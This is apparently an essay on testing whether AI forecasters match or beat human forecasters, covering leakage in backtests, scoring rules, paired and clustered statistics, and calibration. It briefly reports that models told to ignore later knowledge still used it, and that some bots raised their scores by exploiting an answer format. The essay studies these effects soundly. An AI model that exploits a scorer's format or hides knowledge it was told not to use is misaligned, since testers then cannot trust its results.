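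The researchers also gave an AI model 93 questions for which Google had returned the answer. Its Brier score was 0.24 when it saw only clean pages and 0.11 when it saw only pages with serious leaks. The effect would be smaller in an ordinary backtest, where leaks are mixed with many clean pages and some questions have no leaks. But even a tenth of the difference would exceed the 0.01 improvement people could make to the AI's score in the earlier example with two signals.

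Removing every page with later information would still leave a subtler leak, because today's search engine ranks the old pages, and its rankings can reflect later events. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020, the top results were about American politics, although the date became strongly associated with politics only in January 2021.

An AI may also have learned the outcome during training. Developers state a knowledge cutoff, the date after which a model's knowledge is supposed to end, but they offer it as guidance for users and don't guarantee it. Paleka and colleagues told a version of GPT-4o, whose stated cutoff was October 2023, that its cutoff was a month later. It then gave the correct date of a meeting between the American and Chinese presidents in mid-November, though it could have guessed the date from earlier reports. Paleka and colleagues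 suggest leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff. The model's release date is the only strict limit, unless the developer later adds news to the model's standing instructions.

Telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't reliably stop it from using that knowledge. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) told nine models to use only knowledge from before 2023, then tested them on 201 questions that had settled before all the models' cutoffs and 276 that had settled after them. If the instruction had worked, the models should have done about equally well on both sets, as human forecasters did (their Brier scores were 0.232 and 0.243). But the instruction removed only 48% of the models' advantage on the older questions. One model, asked whether a new country would join NATO in 2023, answered 100% and cited parliamentary votes it was supposed to ignore.

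Reading a model's reasoning doesn't reliably reveal this kind of leakage. Among models trained to reason, 98.8% of the written explanations contained no reference to later events, yet these models had a larger remaining advantage than the others. Changes in a model's scores at its cutoff are more revealing. GPT-5.1's Brier score worsened by about 0.13 at its cutoff in September 2024, while that of a DeepSeek model worsened by about 0.17 at its cutoff four months later. If harder questions had caused these changes, both models would have worsened at the same time.

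Several backtests published in 2026 try to prevent leakage. The safest approach is to collect documents before the outcomes exist and block everything else. *FutureSim* (2026) releases news articles to the AI day by day from a collection of 7.36 million, with web search switched off. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) argues that a frozen collection stops the AI from researching freely. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) keeps web search but filters results by date, uses a language model to remove later pages, applies date limits to other tools and blocks the websites used to settle the questions.

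*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) combines an archive with screened web search. Its backtest, FABench, has 287 questions posed as of 1 July 2026, and the archive holds about 20 million news pages captured before that date. A language model screens other web pages without being given the question or the answer, so its decisions cannot depend on the outcome. The filter in Agentic Time Machine is given the answer, and it once withheld a legitimate forecast of an award nomination because the forecast had come true.

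Two checks suggest that leakage in FABench is limited. Searching only the archive, whose pages were captured before July and so cannot reveal later events, gave the AIs about four-fifths of the improvement they got from searching both sources. Without any search, the best model had a Brier score of about 0.20, against 0.25 for answering 50% every time. That rules out widespread knowledge of the outcomes, but a model that knew 19% of them and answered 50% to the rest would get the same score. Partial knowledge is a concern because most of the models came out after 1 July, so the test relies on their stated cutoffs. Some of the first questions were written by people or systems that could see the outcomes.

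A careful backtest is useful for improving an AI or comparing versions. A prospective test is much safer for supporting a claim of efficiency, which can depend on small differences in scores.

### Which questions

Two ongoing benchmarks, ForecastBench and Metaculus's FutureEval, are both prospective but choose their questions very differently. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) uses an automated system that draws equally on nine sources. Four are prediction markets or forecasting platforms. The other five are databases, whose entries the system inserts into templates to produce questions such as whether a company's shares will close higher on a given date or whether protests in Niger will increase.

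Database questions are plentiful and have clear answers. They tend to favour machines, because an AI can calculate how often each of hundreds of series has risen without getting tired, while few people know anything about protests in Niger that isn't in the database. If people fail to correct an AI on such questions, that is weak evidence that they couldn't correct its forecasts of an election. The tester also has to choose thresholds without looking at the outcomes. FABench uses fixed rules, such as asking whether British growth will exceed the figure first published for the previous quarter.

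Questions from forecasting platforms tend to favour people, because people write and answer questions on subjects they already follow. Paleka and colleagues note that Polymarket concentrates on sports and cryptocurrency prices, while Manifold, another platform, has many personal questions such as "Will I go to the gym today?" The person asking that question has relevant information that no AI could find. But an AI may be able to find and copy other people's forecasts on platform questions.

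Experienced Metaculus staff, who also write questions for clients, write and select the questions in FutureEval. They aim for subjects that matter to decisions and largely avoid entertainment. These questions are closer to what a ministry or company would ask, but an organisation testing an AI for its own use should include questions from its own decision-makers. Its staff may have private information relevant to those questions, which would give them an advantage over the AI. Decision-makers' questions are also fewer and often vague, and a question about a policy's effects can't be resolved if the organisation doesn't adopt the policy.

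The format of the answers can favour one side too. Forecasters in FutureEval give probability distributions over quantities as well as yes-or-no forecasts. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, which covers the tournament of early 2026, reports that some bots (automated forecasters) raised their scores on questions about counts by putting all their probability on whole numbers. People could not easily do the same because they had to draw their distributions on a screen. Metaculus changed the format of those questions when it noticed the problem.

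A result applies only to the kinds of questions in the sample. Half of ForecastBench's 1,000 questions for AIs are about combinations of two events, but none of the 200 questions for people are, so the benchmark cannot be used to compare AIs with people on combinations. Accuracy can also vary widely by topic. In FABench, the models' typical Brier scores with full search ranged from about 0.14 on health to about 0.26 on culture.

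Averages can also hide a subject on which people have an advantage. Suppose 5% of the questions are about a region that reviewers know well, and the reviewers can correct errors of 0.2 in the AI's forecasts on those questions. This improves the score on those questions by 0.04, but the overall average by only 0.002. A tester who suspects such an advantage should include enough questions on that subject to analyse them separately.

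### Which people

A panel's average forecast is a stronger opponent than a typical member of the panel. For $n$ people with forecasts $p_i$ and average $\bar p$,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i-Y)^2 = (\bar p-Y)^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i-\bar p)^2.$$

The left side is the members' average Brier score. The last term is positive whenever they disagree, so the averaged forecast has a lower, and therefore better, score. If three people forecast 50%, 70% and 90% and the event happens, their average score is 0.117, while their averaged forecast of 70% scores 0.09. Using the median usually brings a similar benefit, though the equation doesn't guarantee it.

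However, a median can be a weak opponent in a test of efficiency. Suppose nine people forecast 60%, a tenth person has read the decisive document and forecasts 90%, and the AI forecasts 70%. Compared with the median, the AI's forecast looks too high, but the tenth person knows it is too low. That one person is enough to refute efficiency, so the tester should keep every individual forecast.

If human forecasters can deliberate, one who has seen a document the others haven't can tell them about it. FutureEval allows this. Its human benchmark is a group of ten Metaculus Pro Forecasters, whom Metaculus pays and selects for their past accuracy. They can see one another's forecasts and discuss them in comments, and Metaculus then takes the median for yes-or-no questions. ForecastBench instead has two human benchmarks, the median forecast of superforecasters and the median forecast of the general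 public.

The choice of human opponents can change the result. Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* concludes that bots are better than the public, competitive with active forecasters and worse than the best forecasters. Even with the same people and questions, comparing teams can give a different impression from comparing individuals. In spring 2026, according to Metaculus, a team of ten bots was statistically indistinguishable from a team of the ten Pros, but nine of the Pros individually ranked above every bot.

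The more people testers compare when picking the best individuals, the more likely it is that somebody comes top by luck. FutureEval chooses its bot team by ranking the bots on questions that the Pros don't answer. Testers can similarly use one set of questions to find human reviewers who seem able to correct the AI and another to check whether they can. They also have to set the rule for choosing the team before they see the results. In spring 2026, teams of two to ten bots performed similarly and larger ones did worse, so anyone who chose the size afterwards could have influenced the result. In their report on an earlier FutureEval tournament, Wilson and Bash say that they simplified the rule for choosing bots before they knew the results.

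Many forecasters now use AI tools, so banning the tools would make the human side less realistic. But if a person using another AI corrects the AI under test, the correction may come entirely from the tool. The tester can check this by also recording the tool's own forecasts, made without human input. If the tool's corrections are just as good, the test has shown that the AI under test is inefficient relative to people with that tool, but not that people contribute any judgement of their own.

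The tester also has to decide whether people and AIs forecast once or keep updating. Metaculus does not require updating in its normal FutureEval tournaments and scores the forecasts that stand when a question closes. This limits the advantage of following the news more closely. With continued updating, an AI that checks the news every hour could beat a person with better judgement who checks once a week. But a single forecast does not measure how well an AI responds to new evidence, so testing a claim about an AI that monitors events continuously requires updating.

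### What each side may see

Even a short delay gives the side that forecasts later more news. ForecastBench prepares its questions ten days before forecasts are due, to leave time to survey people, and sends them to AI teams 24 hours before the deadline. A person who answers early in that period could miss more than a week of news. AI teams get only a day to answer the 1,000 questions so that developers cannot do much of the forecasting by hand.

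FutureEval's timing matches the two sides more closely. The Pros have three days for each question, and the bots forecast during the last hour and a half. Pros who revise their forecasts near the end have almost the same news as the bots, plus more time to think. In 2024, Metaculus gave bots 24 hours. It already hid both sides' forecasts while questions were open, so neither could copy the other.

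Hiding the AI's forecasts from the human forecasters allows a fair comparison of accuracy, but an organisation considering human review wants to know what people can do after seeing the AI's forecast. The tester can study both by asking reviewers to record their own forecasts first, then showing them the AI's and recording their revisions. The first forecasts show what reviewers know independently, and the revisions show whether they can use that knowledge to correct the AI. If reviewers saw the AI's forecast first, the tester could not separate their knowledge from its influence.

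The test can either show or withhold market prices, as long as it applies the same rule to both sides. ForecastBench gave some versions of its models the market price supplied with the question, which it calls the freeze value. FABench tries to keep prices away from its AIs by rejecting pages from known prediction-market sites. If only the people see the price, they may correct the AI just by moving its forecast towards the market's. If only the AI sees it, people may seem to have nothing to add when they would have done just as well with the same price.

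The table compares ForecastBench as Karger and colleagues described it in 2025 with FutureEval's tournament of spring 2026.

| Choice | ForecastBench | FutureEval |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 1,000 every two weeks, from platforms and databases | 297 scored over about three months, some written for the tournament and some from Metaculus's main site |
| Answers | Probabilities of events, including combinations | Probabilities, choices among several options and distributions over quantities |
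| Time until the outcome | For database questions, from 7 days to 10 years | Up to about five months |
| Human opponents | Medians of superforecasters and of the public, on 200 questions | Ten Pros who can confer, on 99 scored questions |
| AI side | Individual models and systems | Individual bots and a team of the ten best |
| Time to answer | Up to ten days for people, 24 hours for AIs | Three days for Pros, the last 90 minutes for bots |
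| Human forecasts | Some models see the shown price | Bots cannot see the Pros' forecasts |
| Missing AI forecasts | Replaced by the crowd's forecast on market questions and by 50% on database questions | Left out of the team's forecast |

ForecastBench's size and range make it better suited to tracking many AIs over time. FutureEval's human opponents forecast under better conditions, but on far fewer questions. Neither design includes a stage in which people revise an AI's forecast, so the most direct test of efficiency requires adding one.

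### What to write down before the first forecast

Metaculus warned in 2024 that, once results are known, somebody can usually find a scoring method that supports the conclusion they prefer. The same is true of choosing questions and opponents. A tester should publish a dated plan, or lodge it with someone independent, that fixes:

- The claim, including the kinds of question it covers, how far ahead the forecasts look and which people the AI is supposed to be efficient relative to.
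- The exact version of the AI, its instructions and tools, and what happens if the developer changes any of them during the test.
- The source of the questions, the rule for sampling them and the planned number in each subject that the tester will analyse separately.
- Who settles the questions, from which sources and without seeing whose forecasts. The plan also needs a rule for cancelling questions, since Metaculus cancelled 30 of 327 in spring 2026.
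- How the tester will choose the people, whether they may confer or use AI tools, and how the tester will combine their forecasts.
- When each side receives a question, when its forecast becomes final and whether it may see prices or the other side's forecasts.
- What happens when a forecast is missing. In FABench, two OpenAI models declined some political questions, and scoring them only on the rest could have changed their averages.
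- The scoring rule and the weight of each question. For $N$ logically related questions, Metaculus proposed a weight of $\log_2(N+1)/(N+1)$ each, so that three of them count as one and a half.
- The main comparison, and the size of human correction that would count against the claim.

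## Comparing accuracy and judging how sure the result is

Once the questions have resolved, a tester can calculate average scores in minutes, but deciding whether a difference between them reflects skill is harder. The answer depends on the scoring rule, whether both sides answered the same questions, and how many unrelated events those questions cover.

### Proper scoring rules

Some reasonable-looking scoring rules reward dishonest forecasts. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* considers a rule that gives forecasters a score equal to the probability they assigned to whatever happened. If the question is whether a fair die will show a six, the honest forecast of 17% scores 0.72 on average, while a forecast of 5% scores 0.80 and a forecast of 0% scores even higher.

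The Brier score doesn't have this flaw. As shown earlier, its expected value is $q(1-q)+(p-q)^2$ when the event has probability $q$ and the forecast is $p$, so the honest forecast, $p=q$, gets the best expected score.

The logarithmic score uses the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. With the sign reversed, so that lower is again better, its expected value is $-q\ln p-(1-q)\ln(1-p)$. The slope of this with respect to $p$ is

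$$\frac{p-q}{p(1-p)},$$

which is negative below $q$ and positive above it, so the best forecast is again $p=q$. The denominator is tiny when $p$ is close to 0 or 1, which makes errors there far more costly than under the Brier score.

This can reverse a ranking. Suppose 99 out of 100 events happen. One forecaster gave every event 99.99%, and another gave every event 95%.

| Forecast for every event | Brier score | Logarithmic penalty |
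|---|---|---|
| 99.99% | 0.0100 | 0.092 |
| 95% | 0.0115 | 0.081 |

The bolder forecaster has the better Brier score, but the more cautious one has the better logarithmic score. Metaculus prefers logarithmic scores because it wants to forecast rare events with large consequences, where the difference between 1% and 0.01% matters. But under logarithmic scoring, a single wrongly recorded answer can decide the comparison. Paleka and colleagues derive a formula for capping forecasts. If 5% of answers are wrong and true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best caps under this formula are about 9% and 91%.

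Average Brier scores also give little weight to skill on rare events. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test in which half the questions are coin flips and half are about events with a 5% chance. Perfect foresight on the rare events would improve the average score by only 0.024. Cutting the score on the coin flips from 0.25 to 0.15 would improve it by 0.05. They recommend reporting both scores, along with calibration. If the AI does better on one score and the humans on the other, the tester should look for a few extreme forecasts that explain the difference.

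### Comparing forecasts on the same questions

Most of the variation in scores comes from the questions. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) attributes 85.2% of the variance in its main set of Brier scores to which question a model was answering and 0.5% to which model was answering. Testers can remove the question's contribution by comparing the two sides one question at a time. If $h_i$ is the human forecast for question $i$ and $p_i$ is the AI's, the paired difference is

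$$d_i = (h_i-Y_i)^2 - (p_i-Y_i)^2,$$

which is positive when the AI did better. If the questions are independent, the standard error of the average difference is $s/\sqrt{n}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the $d_i$.

Pairing can reveal a difference that is unclear from separate averages. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) compared AI models on about 1,500 settled Polymarket questions, without web search. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.183 (95% confidence interval 0.173 to 0.193) and its successor Opus 4.6 scored 0.192 (0.181 to 0.203). Although these intervals overlap, the paired difference was 0.009 in favour of the older model, with an interval from 0.001 to 0.017. Pairing helped because the Claude models tended to do badly on the same questions. On average, the squared errors of two Claude models had a correlation of 0.75.

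Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, a proposal for scoring AI forecasts against Polymarket prices, show where the remaining noise comes from. Expanding the squares gives $d = h^2-p^2-2Y(h-p)$. For a given question, everything here is fixed except $Y$, so the standard deviation is

$$2\,|h-p|\sqrt{q(1-q)}.$$

If the AI and the human forecasters give the same probability, their scores are equal whatever happens, so the question gives no evidence about who is more accurate. If their probabilities differ by 0.15 on an event with a 50% chance of happening, the standard deviation of the difference in their scores is 0.15.

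### Questions with a shared cause

Paired differences can still be correlated across questions. The economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published the standard test for one version of this problem in 1995. It divides the average difference by a standard error that allows for correlation over time:

$$DM = \frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\left(\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{m}\gamma_k\right)/n}}.$$

Here $\gamma_0$ is the variance of the differences, $\gamma_k$ is the covariance between differences $k$ periods apart, and $m$ is the longest gap at which the tester expects differences to be correlated. The test suits regular series, such as quarterly forecasts of inflation a year ahead, where successive forecasts cover overlapping periods. It assumes that the average lead and the covariances are stable, which may not hold if the developer updates the AI halfway through.

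Questions about world events are more often related through a shared cause than through their order in time. The tester can put all the questions that depend on the same election or war into one cluster, then add up the differences within each cluster before calculating the standard error:

$$SE = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_g\Big(\sum_{i \in g}(d_i-\bar d)\Big)^2},$$

where $g$ runs over the clusters. Suppose 1,000 questions fall into 100 clusters of ten, and differences within a cluster have a correlation of 0.2. The variance of the average is 2.8 times what it would be with independent questions, so the 1,000 questions are worth about 360.

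Pairing doesn't remove this problem. If the AI gave higher probabilities than the humans to everything one party had promised, the election result would push all those differences in the same direction. The formula is also unreliable with only a few clusters and usually makes the result look too certain. The tester should define the clusters before seeing any outcomes. Li and colleagues calculated their intervals by resampling individual questions, so the intervals are probably too narrow if many of the questions were related.

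### How many questions a test needs

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true average difference of $\delta$ at the two-sided 5% level, a test needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

independent questions, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the paired differences. If $\sigma = 0.15$, detecting a difference of 0.01 takes about 1,760 questions, and detecting 0.02 takes about 440. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov get 1,392 and 348 from the same standard deviation because they use a one-sided test, which looks only for a lead over the market.

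Published results give a rough check on the figure of 0.15. The five confidence intervals that Li and colleagues report for pairs of AI models imply standard deviations between 0.13 and 0.21. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of ForecastBench's data, compares the superforecasters' median with market prices on 57 questions, and its interval implies a much lower standard deviation of about 0.065. The superforecasters had seen an earlier market price, which probably kept their forecasts close to the market's.

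| Comparison | Standard deviation | Questions to detect 0.01 | Questions to detect 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median and market price | 0.065 | 330 | 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 | 0.13 | 1,320 | 330 |
| Assumed value | 0.15 | 1,760 | 440 |
| Small and large Qwen models | 0.21 | 3,460 | 860 |

None of these comparisons is between an AI and human experts working independently, so a tester should estimate the standard deviation from a pilot. Clustering further raises the number of questions needed, from 1,760 to about 4,900 in the example with clusters of ten.

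Tests with human experts are usually much smaller. With a standard deviation of 0.15, the 99 questions that Metaculus's Pros answered in spring 2026 would be enough to detect a Brier difference of about 0.042. ForecastBench's 200 questions for people would be enough to detect a difference of about 0.030.

A human correction can be easier to detect than an equally large lead in a contest, because small changes to the forecasts add little noise. In the earlier example with two signals, people move each forecast by 0.1 and improve the score by 0.01. The paired differences have a standard deviation of about 0.077, so 470 questions would be enough to detect the improvement.

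These calculations assume that the tester fixes the number of questions in advance. Anyone who wants to check the results as they arrive and stop early needs a test designed for that.

### When the two sides answered different questions

ForecastBench's superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, before many of the AIs now on the leaderboard existed. If the two sides answered different questions, raw averages favour whoever got the easier ones. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, explain how ForecastBench adjusts for this. If $S_i$ is the Brier score on question $i$, $\gamma_i$ is the question's estimated difficulty and $\bar\gamma$ is the average difficulty, the adjusted score is

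$$S_i - \gamma_i + \bar\gamma.$$

On market questions, a question's difficulty is the Brier score of the market price. On database questions, ForecastBench estimates difficulty with a regression that splits each score into a part for the forecaster, a part for the question and a remainder. If two forecasters answered the same questions, the difficulties cancel, leaving the ordinary paired difference in their scores.

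If the AI system and the human forecasters answered different questions, comparing their accuracy requires something that links the two sets. On market questions the link is the market price, and on database questions it is other AI models that answered both sets. GPT-4.5 had no questions in common with the superforecasters, and Bastani and colleagues describe that comparison as fully extrapolated. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, makes the same point in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*. In *Not So Fast*, it adds that a comparison with forecasts from 2024 gives little evidence of what superforecasters could do now.

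The adjustment also assumes that a harder question is harder by the same amount for everybody, but Dominus found that when the market's Brier score on a question was 0.1 higher, the average forecaster's was only 0.067 higher. Subtracting the market's full score therefore makes forecasters who answered harder questions look better than they are. An average forecaster whose questions were harder by 0.05 would appear 0.016 better than an equally skilled one. But the effect was smaller for strong forecasters, and allowing for it changed the superforecasters' lead over the market only from 0.0173 to 0.0179. *An IRT forecasting model* proposes a more flexible adjustment, borrowed from educational testing, which also estimates how sharply each question separates good forecasters from bad ones.

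ForecastBench converts the average adjusted score $\bar S$ into a Brier Index, $100(1-\sqrt{\bar S})$, where higher is better. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged to a reader that this conversion doesn't guarantee a proper score. The ranking is unaffected because a lower average score always gives a higher index. But the index also depends on $\bar\gamma$, which changes as questions are added. The superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although according to Dominus their adjusted lead over the market had not changed. Significance tests should therefore use score differences rather than the index.

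Metaculus adjusts for question difficulty by comparing each forecaster with the others on the same question. Its peer score is 100 times the difference between a forecaster's logarithmic score and the average of everyone else's. If three people forecast 90%, 70% and 50% and the event happens, their peer scores are about +42, +4 and −46. The scores on a question always add up to zero.

Peer scores from different questions are comparable only if the opponents are about equally strong, since a forecaster can do well by choosing questions that attract weak opponents. Metaculus ranks forecasters in tournaments by total peer score and gives zero for unanswered questions, so the rankings also reward answering more questions. A head-to-head score avoids both problems by comparing two forecasters only on questions that both answered. The only assumption is that these questions are representative of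 the domain the claim covers.

### "Not significantly different" and "equal"

A test that finds no significant difference may have been too small to detect one. In the last quarter of 2024, according to Metaculus, its bots trailed the Pros by 8.9 points, with a 95% interval from 18.8 points behind to 1 point ahead ($p = 0.079$). The difference was not significant at the 5% level, but the interval included large leads for the Pros and a lead of at most 1 point for the bots. In the next two quarters, the bots trailed by about 18 and 20 points, and both gaps were significant.

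The same caution applies to the claim in the title of the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Dominus reports that the institute tested whether the leading AI system and superforecasters were equally accurate and got a p-value of 0.41, so equally accurate forecasters would often produce a gap as large as the one observed. This doesn't mean there is a 41% chance that they are equally accurate. A small sample could produce the same p-value even if the true gap were large.

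To support a claim of equality, the tester has to rule out differences large enough to matter. In an equivalence test, the tester chooses a margin beforehand, say 0.01, and then runs two one-sided tests at the 5% level. One tests whether the data rule out the AI being worse by 0.01 or more, and the other tests whether they rule out its being better by 0.01 or more. Both are ruled out exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between -0.01 and 0.01. The three results in the table are invented and assume a standard deviation of 0.15.

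| Independent questions | Average AI lead | 90% interval | Significant difference at 5%? | Equivalent within 0.01? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 0.002 | −0.003 to 0.007 | No | Yes |
| 270 | 0.002 | −0.013 to 0.017 | No | No |
| 6,800 | 0.005 | 0.002 to 0.008 | Yes | Yes |

With 270 questions, the tester can't tell whether the AI and the human forecasters are equally accurate or one has a lead that matters. A test with 6,800 questions shows that the AI is more accurate, but by less than the margin the tester chose as meaningful. If the two are equally accurate, a test needs about 1,930 questions to have an 80% chance of showing that their scores are within 0.01 of each other.

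The tester should base the margin on the decision the forecasts will support and set it before seeing the interval, because choosing it afterwards could make almost any result pass. If the organisation only needs to know that the AI isn't much worse than its human forecasters, one of the two tests is enough.

### Topping a table without skill

A developer can reach the top of a leaderboard by entering many systems. If 20 entries are exactly as good as the human benchmark and their luck is independent, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will look significantly better than the humans. On 440 questions with a standard deviation of 0.15, the best of them would lead by about 0.013 on average. Versions of the same model make similar errors, so entering many of them would help less, but the developer would still be reporting its luckiest version.

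Dominus allowed for this when testing 527 ForecastBench entries against the market price, using a correction that limits the expected share of false findings to 5%. None was significantly better than the market, and 442 were significantly worse. Without the correction, two looked better: the superforecasters' median and an AI system called Cassi. Dominus argues that their uncorrected results are fair to use because other people had already singled them out. That argument is convincing for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark from the start, but less so for Cassi, which attracted attention because it had done well on the same leaderboard. The safest remedy is to test the winner again on new questions.

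A forecaster can also win by gambling on a single election result, as Paleka and colleagues warn. Suppose two parties are equally likely to win, and there are 500 questions about later events. Each event has a 2/3 chance of happening if the first party wins and a 1/3 chance if the second wins. The honest forecast is 50% for every question, with a Brier score of 0.25. A gambler who assumes the first party will win forecasts 2/3 every time. The gambler's expected score is 0.222 if that party wins and 0.333 if it loses, or 0.278 on average.

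The gambler is the worse forecaster but has about a 50% chance of beating the honest one. A proper scoring rule gives the honest forecaster the best expected score, but not the best chance of coming first. If a second gambler backs the other party, the honest forecaster will almost certainly lose to one of them, and a single developer could enter both gamblers.

All 500 questions belong to a single cluster because they depend on the same election, so the test covers only one independent event. A paired test that treated the questions as independent would usually put the winning gambler's lead at about four standard errors, making it look convincing. Repeating the test in other periods helps only if the forecast dates change too, so that each major event affects only one period.

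### What a clear win leaves untested

An AI that avoids all these problems and beats the human forecasters by a wide margin could still make errors that anyone could correct. For example, it might give 95% to events that happen 85% of the time and 5% to events that happen 15% of the time. Its Brier score would be 0.1375, far better than the 0.2275 of calibrated people who only ever forecast 65% or 35%. Yet anyone who noticed the pattern could improve the AI's score to 0.1275 by changing 95% to 85% and 5% to 15%. Wang and colleagues point out that people who weigh a probability against costs to make a decision need the probability itself to be right, which a good Brier score doesn't guarantee.

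Even a calibrated AI with a large lead can be open to human correction, as in the example with two signals.

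## Checking calibration, and why a calibrated forecaster can still be beaten

The easiest way to correct an AI's forecasts is to change the numbers without reading the questions, as in the earlier example of replacing every 95% with 85%. A calibration check tests for errors that such a rule could remove. An AI that fails the check is inefficient relative to anyone who can keep a record of its forecasts, but an AI that passes may still make other predictable errors.

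### Reliability diagrams and their bins

To draw a reliability diagram, a tester sorts the forecasts into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and plots the share of events that happened in each bin against the bin's average forecast. The points for a calibrated AI lie close to the diagonal. If events given high probabilities happen less often than stated, and events given low probabilities happen more often, the AI is overconfident. If the pattern is reversed, the AI is underconfident, and its forecasts are too close to 50%.

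The expected calibration error (ECE) summarises the diagram in one number. If bin $b$ holds $n_b$ of the $n$ forecasts, with an average forecast of $\bar p_b$ and a share $\bar y_b$ of events that happened, then

$$ECE = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,|\bar y_b-\bar p_b|.$$

The expected calibration error (ECE) depends on the choice of bins. Suppose an AI gives 62% to events that happen 72% of the time, and 68% to an equal number of events that happen 58% of the time. In a single bin from 60% to 70%, the two errors cancel and the ECE is zero, but with bins five points wide, the ECE is 0.10.

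Narrow bins hold fewer questions, so chance has a larger effect on the frequency in each bin. If a perfectly calibrated AI spreads 300 forecasts evenly over ten bins, its expected ECE is about 0.06. With 30 bins it is about 0.10, and with 1,000 forecasts in ten bins it is about 0.03. Comparing ECEs from tests with different bins or numbers of questions can therefore be misleading. A tester can estimate how much chance contributes by repeatedly simulating outcomes from the AI's forecasts and calculating the ECE each time.

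### Murphy's decomposition

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to separate a forecaster's calibration from its ability to tell events apart. Group the questions by the forecast they received. If $n_k$ questions received the forecast $p_k$, a share $\bar y_k$ of those events happened, and the share for all questions is $\bar y$, then

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(p_k-\bar y_k)^2}_{\text{miscalibration}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(\bar y_k-\bar y)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar y(1-\bar y)}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

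Uncertainty is the score you would get by forecasting the overall frequency for every question, so it depends only on the questions. Resolution measures how far each group's frequency is from the overall frequency. The equation is exact when all forecasts in a group are identical, and approximate when the groups are bins of different forecasts.

In the earlier example with two signals, half of all the events happen, so uncertainty is 0.25.

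| Forecaster | Miscalibration | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, with signal A | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Humans, with signal B | 0 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Someone with both signals | 0 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Average of the AI's and humans' forecasts | 0.025 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.175 |

Both the AI and the humans pass a calibration check. A person who holds signal B could still improve on the AI's forecasts by 0.01, the amount of resolution the AI is missing.

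The last row shows why averaging made the AI's score worse. The averages have as much resolution as the forecasts of someone with both signals, but they are too close to 50%. Events with an average forecast of 70% happen 90% of the time, and those at 60% happen 70% of the time. A committee that noticed this could reach a score of 0.15 by replacing 70% with 90%, 60% with 70%, and so on. The AI is therefore efficient relative to people who can only average forecasts, but not relative to people who can also recalibrate the averages.

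### Recalibration as a test of efficiency

A recalibration curve turns each stated probability $p$ into a corrected one, $p'$. A common choice is the logistic curve, also known as Platt scaling:

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = a\ln\frac{p}{1-p}+b.$$

With $b=0$, a value of $a$ above 1 moves forecasts away from 50%, and a value between 0 and 1 moves them towards it. Changing $b$ raises or lowers all the forecasts.

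To test efficiency, the tester fits $a$ and $b$ on questions that settled before the test began, then applies the resulting curve, unchanged, to the AI's later forecasts. The tester compares the scores of the original and recalibrated forecasts on each question. If the recalibrated forecasts score better by more than chance can explain, the AI was inefficient, because anyone with its earlier record could have predicted the direction of its errors. In the earlier example with forecasts of 95% and 5%, detecting the gain of 0.01 takes about 400 independent questions.

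If a tester fits and judges the curve on the same questions, almost every AI will look inefficient. With 300 questions, adjusting ten bins separately would appear to improve even a perfectly calibrated AI's score by about 0.006. On new questions, the same adjustments would worsen its score by about as much. A logistic curve has only two parameters, so the false gain would be about 0.001.

Metaculus found that logistic recalibration improved bots' Brier scores by an average of 0.016 on yes-or-no questions from the first half of 2025, and by 0.005 on multiple-choice questions. The 0.016 gain is larger than the 0.01 that a person with signal B could add, and overfitting two parameters is unlikely to explain it. The result applies to bots built on the models of that period. Developers who recalibrate their bots' forecasts before submitting them may already have removed such errors.

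*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecasting system that the investment firm Bridgewater built on OpenAI's o3 model. The paper reports that language models give forecasts too close to 50%, such as 60% for an event with a true chance of 85%, and suggests that training on human feedback is the likely cause. In one case, o3 calculated that a swimming record had a better than 99% chance of surviving any given week, but forecast 97%, partly to allow for unknowns. That example is weak evidence by itself, because the Paris Olympics were about to begin and some caution was reasonable.

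The scores are better evidence. The researchers set $b=0$ and $a=\sqrt3$, a value other researchers had proposed in 2022. This curve turns 60% into 67% and 80% into 92%. On ForecastBench questions from July 2024, it improved the system's Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. A curve they fitted on a different set of questions improved it only to 0.1104. Both results come from a backtest, and the researchers compared several methods on these questions before choosing one.

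Some of this hedging may come from averaging, since the system's score of 0.1140 is for the average of its forecasts from ten runs. Averaging can pull forecasts too close to 50%, as it did for the committee. The superforecasters' median forecast also improved with recalibration, with a best value of $a$ of 1.72, close to $\sqrt3$. Recalibrating only one side of a comparison therefore gives that side an advantage.

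### Results for particular models

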